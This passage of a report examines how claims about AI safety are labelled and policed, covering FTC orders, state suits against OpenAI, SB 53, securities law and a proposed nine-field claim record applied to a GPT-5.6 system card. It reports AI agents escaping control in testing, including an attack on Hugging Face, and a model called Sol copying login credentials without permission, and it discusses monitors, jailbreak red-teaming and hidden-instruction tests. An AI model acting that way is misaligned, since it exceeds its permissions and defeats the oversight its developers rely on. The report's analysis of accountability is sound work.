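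The order requires Workado to keep the evidence behind its claims. It must also post a description of that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works. This is close to a mandatory label for evidential status, although it binds only one company. The FTC has since finalized the order. Neither the order nor the policy specifies how much testing is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standards of evidence for AI performance claims as still developing.

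### How the FTC's approach has changed

The FTC can also undo its orders. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing service that people could use to generate fake customer reviews. The agency concluded that the possibility of misuse didn't make the tool illegal.

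The Workado order fits the new approach better, because it concerned what the company said about its own product. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, cites it as an example of continuing enforcement. In August, the FTC (2026) also finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" advertising service. The firms had allegedly claimed that the service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone, and the firms were reselling email lists.

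In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that bears on AI error rates. As DiResta explains, a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely its AI system is to give wrong answers, though a wrong answer is not necessarily a legal problem in itself. The FTC also wants disclosures about a system's unexpected objectives to be clear and conspicuous, not hidden in terms of service. If regulators treated safety caveats the same way, a company would find it hard to defend a reassuring headline on a launch page by pointing to a caveat on page 98 of a system card.

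### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to harm themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

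OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and will keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections in August, so the allegations may all concern earlier events. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

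Part of OpenAI's defence also needs a status label. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company said the teen version has safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to self-harm, violence and other sensitive content. This phrase describes the safeguards' purpose, and a claim that they do reduce exposure would need a measurement to support it.

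Florida brought the first state suit in June, asking a court to stop OpenAI from "continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe", in the words of EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. California sued in November over OpenAI's conduct during development. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and argues that the July attack on Hugging Face showed otherwise. It also alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

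These allegations are untested too. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. In October, OpenAI had said its review found nothing close to the July incident. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's October statement and California's claim could both be true, because most of those losses of control may have been minor.

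A lawsuit can reveal evidence that no status label would. Outsiders can't observe how a lab supervises its experiments, but a court can order the lab to hand over logs and internal messages. Getting them may take years, and a settlement could keep much of the material private. California complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents.

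### What the new AI laws forbid

Consumer law covers what companies tell their customers. Newer laws also cover what AI developers tell regulators or the public about severe risks.

| Law | Operative words | Statements covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" | Any by a frontier developer about its models' risks or how it manages them |
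| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" | Those in or about the documents the Act requires |
| EU AI Act | "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" | Answers to regulators' requests |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | "deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer" | Marketing to consumers |

SB 53 also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements made "in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest rating of "low" that later proves wrong could therefore be legal, but the lab would have to show that it had reasonable grounds at the time, and a dated record of the evidence would help it do so.

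The law's scope is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Workado's accuracy claim would fall outside the law, as would most statements about ChatGPT's advice to a teenager.

SB 53 does more for documentation. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. If they make a material change to their framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This would address the unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found. When developers redact a document, they must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction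 as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But SB 53 has no equivalent of a journal's correction notice for a report that turns out to be wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The 2025 wording covers omissions, which matter because a document can mislead without containing a false sentence. However, it applies only to developers who mislead "knowingly", and knowledge is hard to prove. Later amendments brought much of the Act closer to California's law, so the final rule may differ from this wording.

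In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must "draw up and keep up-to-date" technical documentation, including the results of evaluations. This documentation is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the models, so the public may never see it. The consumer directive is more useful for public claims. It can apply to an advertisement whose overall presentation is misleading even if every fact in it is correct. CAISS makes a similar complaint about the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Authorities can also demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't supply enough.

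### A legal label for plans

US securities law has had a label for claims about plans since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The Act protects listed companies when investors sue over certain forward-looking statements, including forecasts and management's "plans and objectives". To qualify for the main protection, a company must identify the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the outcome differ from the statement.

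The Act also protects a company if investors can't prove that it had "actual knowledge" that the statement was false or misleading. Either protection is enough on its own, which has led to disputes over whether good warnings can protect a forecast the company knew was false. But a warning is unlikely to count as meaningful if it presents a known problem as a mere possibility. If Larkspur's makers had already cancelled the monitor, warning that it "may be delayed" would not protect them.

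If Larkspur's makers were a listed company, they could write: "We intend to add a monitor in the spring. We have not finished building it, and will delay it if it blocks too many legitimate actions." Investors would then find it hard to sue if the monitor were late. The sentence on the launch page, "Larkspur's monitor stops unauthorised activity", would not have that protection because it is a claim about the present.

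The protection applies only to private lawsuits under securities law. It doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from acting against a company, or a state from suing on behalf of consumers. It also excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic's statement that it had met a threshold based on expected rather than observed progress was in a filing for its offering, so the Act didn't protect it, though courts may still take careful warnings into account. Now that Anthropic is listed, its later forecasts can qualify, as can those of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Act doesn't require any of them to update an outdated forecast.

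Judged claims come under a different rule. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a share-offering document can still mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that states "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer. A lab that told investors "We believe the risk is low" without assessing it could mislead them in much the same way.

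### Voluntary rules for vendors' wording

Some vendors set rules for their own claims. Thales, a French defence and technology company, publishes AGILAB, software for running and recording data and AI workflows. AGILAB's *Evidence Claims Policy* lists the proof required for each permitted claim. For example, the policy allows the statement that AGILAB "records reproducibility evidence" only when the software writes a file documenting the run.

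The policy also lists phrases to avoid, with replacements. "Tamper-proof" becomes "tamper-evident", which is allowed only if a supplied tool recomputes the files' hashes to detect changes. "Certified" becomes "supported by local tests, release proof, or published artifacts". Anyone who adds a new claim must update the policy together with the feature that supports it. If the feature is only planned, they must state that in the claim and keep the claim off badges.

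AI labs could copy this policy almost directly, requiring a test record for "demonstrated" claims and a date for "planned" ones. The policy covers only claims about AGILAB's records, which are much easier to prove than claims about how a model will behave. AGILAB's checking tools can confirm that a file hasn't changed, but they don't rerun the work to check the result. Thales also enforces the policy itself, and publishing it doesn't show that staff follow it.

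An outside verifier, such as the product-testing company UL Solutions, could help with that. Its service, described in *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification*, scores a product out of 100 and awards ratings from Silver to Diamond for scores above 50. The computer maker Lenovo has earned a Diamond rating.

UL advertises its AI rating service as a way to verify claims about how AI systems perform, but the assessment focuses on how well a company describes its data, system architecture and handling of user consent. A company could earn a high rating by openly describing a system that makes frequent mistakes. The rating is useful evidence of disclosure, but a buyer who sees a Diamond rating on the box might reasonably assume that someone has tested the product's safety.

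### Whether liability encourages accuracy or silence

A company can avoid liability for a precise claim by making sure it is accurate, making it vague or not making it. The FTC's rule applies to objective claims, so "built with safety in mind" carries much less legal risk than "fewer than one severe error per 100,000", although it doesn't help a hospital judge the product. Texas investigated Pieces because the company had published an error rate. A competitor with a worse product and no published error rate would have given Texas less to investigate.

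Strict rules can also suppress true and useful claims. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* makes this argument with breakfast cereal, crediting advertisements that contained health information with starting competition between manufacturers that taught the public about nutrition. It also notes that the risk of harm was small if the information had been wrong. Cereal is therefore a poor guide to claims about self-harm or cyberattacks, where a false reassurance could do serious damage and vendors would need more evidence under the FTC's own factors.

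The penalties in the three vendor cases were too mild to deter most companies from making safety claims. Pieces paid nothing, and the published terms of Workado's order include no fine. For a small vendor, an exaggerated accuracy figure might bring in more sales than a later order would cost, so weak enforcement may be a bigger problem than excessive caution. The suits against OpenAI could change this, since at least ten states have sued and California is seeking civil penalties. But if courts penalised OpenAI mainly for what it had disclosed, other labs might disclose less.

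Well-labelled claims carry less legal risk than unlabelled ones. "The release version obeyed 9 of 2,000 hidden instructions in our test" is easier to defend than "Larkspur ignores malicious instructions", because it reports only what the company observed. But the company could also protect itself by making no claim at all. A duty to publish, like the one in SB 53, removes that option for frontier developers, and the good-faith exception reduces their legal risk if they publish an honest mistake.

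Most smaller vendors have no comparable duty, so their customers have to impose one by contract. A hospital could refuse to buy a note-writing tool unless the contract required the same disclosures that Texas required of Pieces, namely what each error rate means, how the vendor calculated it and where the product is known to fail.

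## A combined record for each claim, with a worked example

A hospital that wants those disclosures in its contract and a lab that wants to label its own claims both need a list of what to disclose. No existing practice supplies the whole list, but combining parts from several gives nine fields that would let a competent outsider check a single claim. The table shows the completed fields for Larkspur's test of hidden instructions.

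| Field | Entry for Larkspur | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "The release version obeyed 9 of 2,000 hidden instructions in our test." | Registered outcomes in clinical trials |
| Status | Demonstrated, in a test | Labels on forecasts in securities filings |
| Version and configuration | Larkspur 1.0 with its safeguards on | STREAM and CONSORT-AI |
| Evidence | Link to the test report, with ten sample instructions | The FTC's order against Workado |
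| Uncertainty | 0.45%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 0.9% if the runs were independent | CONSORT for test results, the IPCC's scales for judgments |
| Who checked it | Company staff only | Audit cards |
| What is withheld, and why | The other 1,990 instructions, because attackers could reuse them | California's SB 53 and METR's redaction statements |
| Expiry condition | Any change to the model or its safeguards, or 12 months | Triggers in safety frameworks |
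| Correction history | None | Journal notices and labs' changelogs |

The record would have its own web address, and the sentence on the launch page would link to it. To fill in the record, the company would have to change that sentence. It couldn't enter evidence for "Larkspur ignores malicious instructions", because Larkspur obeyed nine such instructions. The monitor could have a record too, with "planned" as its status, the end of spring as its expiry condition and nothing under evidence.

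The uncertainty entry depends on the claim's status. A test result needs an interval, and a forecast from a simulation also needs an estimate of how far the simulation differs from real use. For a plan, readers need to know what could delay or stop it. For a judgment, they need the range of probabilities the people involved would give.

The record includes an expiry condition because a test result remains true of the version tested but may be weak evidence about the version on sale. In *What can an enterprise buyer actually verify about an AI product?*, the developer of Assay, an open-source tool for recording what AI systems do, calls such evidence "stale" and gives the example of a six-month-old evaluation of a model that has had three updates since. A plan expires on its due date, and a judgment expires when something it relied on turns out to be wrong.

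### Safety-case diagrams, readiness levels and audit templates

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), puts each claim in a rectangle and each reference to evidence in a circle, with arrows showing what supports what. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as "undeveloped", meaning the author has not developed the argument for it. *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an international standard for such arguments, also defines "undeveloped argument" but doesn't require a particular notation.

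In a diagram of Larkspur's three claims, the claim about the monitor would have a diamond under it, which is already more information than the launch page gives. But the diamond wouldn't show whether the company hasn't built the monitor, has built it but not tested it, or just hasn't finished the diagram. The circles also wouldn't show whether the evidence came from a test of the real system or from a simulation, because the core notation has no symbol for that difference. The status field supplies the missing information in both cases.

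The diagrams show how claims combine, which a record for a single claim does not. This matters most for judged claims such as "low risk", which rest on several others. The evidence field for a judgment should link to the records of the claims it rests on. A reader could then see, for example, that a "low risk" rating depended on two tests, a forecast and a monitor that nobody had built. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that using the notation doesn't make an argument true, and the same is true of the record.

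NASA's technology readiness levels separate tests by setting. According to the Government Accountability Office's summary, *Technology Readiness Levels*, the scale runs from 1, for early research, to 9, for technology that has worked in its intended environment, and other US agencies use it too. The settings below come from the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*, except for the mention of simulation, which comes from their *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels*.

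| Level | Where the technology has worked | Nearest equivalent for Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A laboratory | Hidden instructions planted in test pages |
| 5 | A relevant environment, which can be simulated | Replayed conversations |
| 7 | The operational environment, as a prototype | A trial in a customer's office |
| 9 | Actual missions | Ordinary use by customers |

The National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) requires documented results from a mission for level 9. "Demonstrated" covers both a laboratory test and a year of ordinary use, which are five levels apart on this scale, so the Larkspur entry adds "in a test".

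The scale also ranks a realistic simulation above a laboratory test, a useful reminder that simulated evidence is not necessarily second best. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 showed that a replay can be better evidence than a difficult test for a claim about ordinary use.

AI products fit the scale less well in other respects. Larkspur's makers could replace its underlying model overnight, and its record of safe use would then be about a different system. The scale also has no place for a judgment. Even its short definitions have needed a lot of explanation. After studying how its own staff used the levels in 2014, NASA began collecting guidance on how to interpret them, and four status labels would similarly need worked examples.

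The closest thing to this record in AI is a worksheet for outsiders reading a lab's documents. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, scores a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories and weights the scores to give a total out of 100. The largest weight, 18, goes to safeguards and the risk that remains after them. As an example, Samadi gives 61 to OpenAI's promise to publish its risk evaluations for major releases.

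Samadi adds a separate rating for confidence in the evidence, since a clear document may rely on tests that no outsider can see. The lowest rating covers claims that depend mainly on "redacted, future-tense, or unspecified evidence". It would be better to separate these, because an auditor could inspect redacted evidence but not a test that hasn't happened. Samadi's worksheet also has no field for past corrections. Unlike the nine fields, it does include the decision that depends on the claim.

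### Five statements from the GPT-5.6 card

Four of these five statements come from the introduction to OpenAI's card, and many readers will read no further. The forecast comes from a later section.

| Short name | Wording in the card | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold blocking | Sol's cyber safeguards "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" | Can't be determined |
| Harassment forecast | About 8.6 in 100,000 turns "would be graded as violating our harassment policy" | Simulated |
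| Red-teaming | "we will run automated red teaming continuously during deployment" | Planned |
| Self-improvement | "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement" | Judged |
| Misaligned behaviour | "absolute rates remain low" | Judged |

The next table shows what the text of the card supplies for five of the other fields.

| Statement | Version and configuration | Evidence | Uncertainty | Who checked it | Withheld, and why |
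|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold blocking | Sol's cyber safeguards, against unnamed "previous models" | Empty | "Roughly" | Empty | Details useful to attackers |
| Harassment forecast | Sol, without the safeguards around it | Replay of GPT-5.5 conversations | Median error factor of 1.2 across categories | OpenAI | Empty |
| Red-teaming | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Details useful to attackers |
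| Self-improvement | Sol, Terra and Luna | Five in-house tests and METR's assessment | Empty | OpenAI, and METR for Sol | Empty |
| Misaligned behaviour | Sol, though the sentence refers to GPT-5.6 | Replayed coding work and monitoring of staff use, with no rate | Empty | OpenAI | Empty |

The expiry condition is empty for all five statements. OpenAI came close to writing one for a different claim. It treats the models as High for biological risk as a precaution, and notes that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". The card does have a change log and dated notes in the text where corrections can be recorded, but neither of the two dated notes changes any of the five statements.

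The tenfold claim has no status because OpenAI gives no data for it. The figure could come from live use, a replay or an estimate, and "activity" could mean messages, conversations or accounts. If the claim means that the new safeguards catch ten times the share of harmful activity that the old ones did, then the old ones caught at most 10%, since the new ones can't catch more than 100%. That would be an alarming admission, and it fits poorly with the card's finding that the monitor making the final blocking decision performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests.

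More probably, the safeguards block ten times as many messages, partly because OpenAI has set a more cautious threshold. OpenAI warns in the next sentence that the measures can get in the way of harmless users. If so, the figure partly reflects that caution, and a reader can't tell how much extra protection the safeguards provide.

The red-teaming promise is the second half of a sentence that combines a demonstrated claim with a plan. In the first half, OpenAI reports having spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks, which is a measure of effort rather than safety. The second half is the plan, and "continuously" sets no minimum. Running one GPU day and night would arguably keep the promise, but it would provide only 8,760 GPU-hours a year, about 1% of the effort before launch.

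In August, after the launch, OpenAI added automated testing results from GPT-Red to the card, but they concern prompt injection, not universal jailbreaks. The plan would be checkable if it read, "Every three months, we will publish how many GPU-hours we spent and how many universal jailbreaks we found."

The sentence about misaligned behaviour also combines two kinds of claim. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, which is a comparison based on evidence, and adds that absolute rates "remain low", which is a judgment. The text gives neither a rate nor a cut-off for "low".

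In a later section, OpenAI describes a real case in which Sol copied login credentials to another machine without permission. Readers can't tell how often to expect something like this. A lab could call the rate "low" if one turn in 700 went seriously wrong, or if one in 100,000 did. Someone whose agent took 100 turns a day would see a case about once a week at the first rate and about once every three years at the second.

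In the same section, OpenAI makes the more informative claim that it has never observed Sol do anything at level 4 of its monitor's 0-to-4 scale for misbehaviour. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The introduction could have said this instead of "low", and given the number of conversations monitored.

The self-improvement claim has plenty of evidence behind it, but the card's text gives no threshold for any of the five tests. OpenAI defines "High" there for cybersecurity but not for self-improvement. In one test, models had to solve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Sol and Terra did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the hard ones. A reader can't tell how many they would have had to solve to count as High. Stating that number would also give the claim an expiry condition.

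METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but that answers the question only if "High" means full automation. Comparing the result with earlier cards doesn't help much either, because OpenAI had just replaced some of its tests. It had good reasons to do so, since one test had become too easy and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

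The harassment forecast is the best documented of the five. It mainly lacks an interval for the 8.6 and a date for comparing it with the real rate. Despite the forecast rise in disallowed sexual content, OpenAI judged that the model "meets our safety bar in this area", but did not state where the bar is.

### When unlabelled claims look better

A lab that labelled only some of its claims could make the others look more reliable than they are. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this effect with political news in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing on Facebook. One group saw no labels. Another saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those labels as well as "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table shows how often people would consider sharing the false headlines.

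| False headlines | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

The "FALSE" label made people less willing to share the headlines that carried it, but more willing to share false headlines without it. Afterwards, 38.3% of the second group said they thought someone had checked and verified the unlabelled headlines. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this inference "is actually perfectly rational", because readers couldn't know whether anyone had checked those headlines. Adding "TRUE" labels reduced the proportion who thought the unlabelled headlines had been verified to 16.0%, and removed the increase in willingness to share the false ones.

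The net effect depends on how many false headlines get a label. In the second group, sharing fell by 13.7 points for labelled false headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unlabelled ones. On those figures, labelling reduces the sharing of false headlines overall only if about a third of them get a label (6.4 ÷ (13.7 + 6.4) = 32%).

These results may not carry over fully to safety claims, because the sharing was hypothetical and the label "FALSE" gives a verdict, whereas "planned" is a description. In an earlier experiment with 5,271 people and a less noticeable warning, the average accuracy rating of unlabelled false headlines rose only from 0.220 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) also reports conflicting findings from research on warnings attached to single items. But Pennycook and colleagues expect the effect in many other areas, and the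 reasoning behind it applies here. If a lab marked three sentences as "planned", readers could fairly assume that the safeguards in the other sentences already existed.

The remedy, as in the experiment, is to leave no ambiguity about unlabelled claims. A lab could label every safety claim in a document, using "status not stated" where it can't decide. If that is too much work at first, it could label one chapter and say at the top of the others that it has not labelled them yet.

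### Gaming, secrecy, cost and importance

A lab could fill in every field and still mislead. Samadi concedes that a lab could name all eight worksheet categories without offering stronger evidence. The obvious way to misuse status labels is to run an easy test and call the result "demonstrated". The claim's exact wording limits this, because the label applies only to the sentence beside it, and readers can see that "resisted 50 attacks from a 2024 list" is a modest achievement.

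Outright false labels are easier to catch. An auditor could pick ten records at random, without telling the lab in advance which ones, and ask to see the evidence. If a fifth of the lab's labels were false, the chance of finding at least one false label among the ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because even the word "planned" could tell an attacker that a safeguard is missing. But the company doesn't have to mention that safeguard in public. The record only stops it from describing the safeguard as if it existed. For tests, a lab can often publish the result without the contents. OpenAI kept its four scenarios for novel biological threats secret and explained why, but showed them to selected outsiders. It still reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from people attempting tasks based on those scenarios. If rivals could learn something from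 the record, the lab could leave it with an auditor or seal it with a hash, as it could with a test plan.

Schemes like this have probably failed more often because of the effort they require than because of secrecy. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation filled in by hand has never been widely adopted and that it repeats work already done for model cards. Their database also shows how little developers volunteer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, outsiders gave the basic settings needed to repeat the test 16.6% of the time, and developers 0.0%.

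Software could fill in the version, settings and evidence link from the test logs. People would still have to write the claim's wording, its status, the reasons for withholding anything and the expiry condition. If that took an hour per claim, 30 important claims would take 30 hours. For comparison, four outside organisations spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before release.

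The labels also don't show how much a claim matters. Readers might take "demonstrated" as a mark of quality and "judged" as a warning, and then focus mostly on claims that are well supported but trivial. If the harassment forecast in the GPT-5.6 card had been wrong by a factor of two, it would probably have changed little. The self-improvement judgment mattered more, because under OpenAI's framework a High rating requires safeguards before release.

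Adding Samadi's field for the decision that depends on a claim, as a tenth line in the record, would fix this. A lab could then sort its records by how serious an error would be and put the self-improvement claim near the top, with the entry: "If this is wrong, we released GPT-5.6 without safeguards that our own framework requires."
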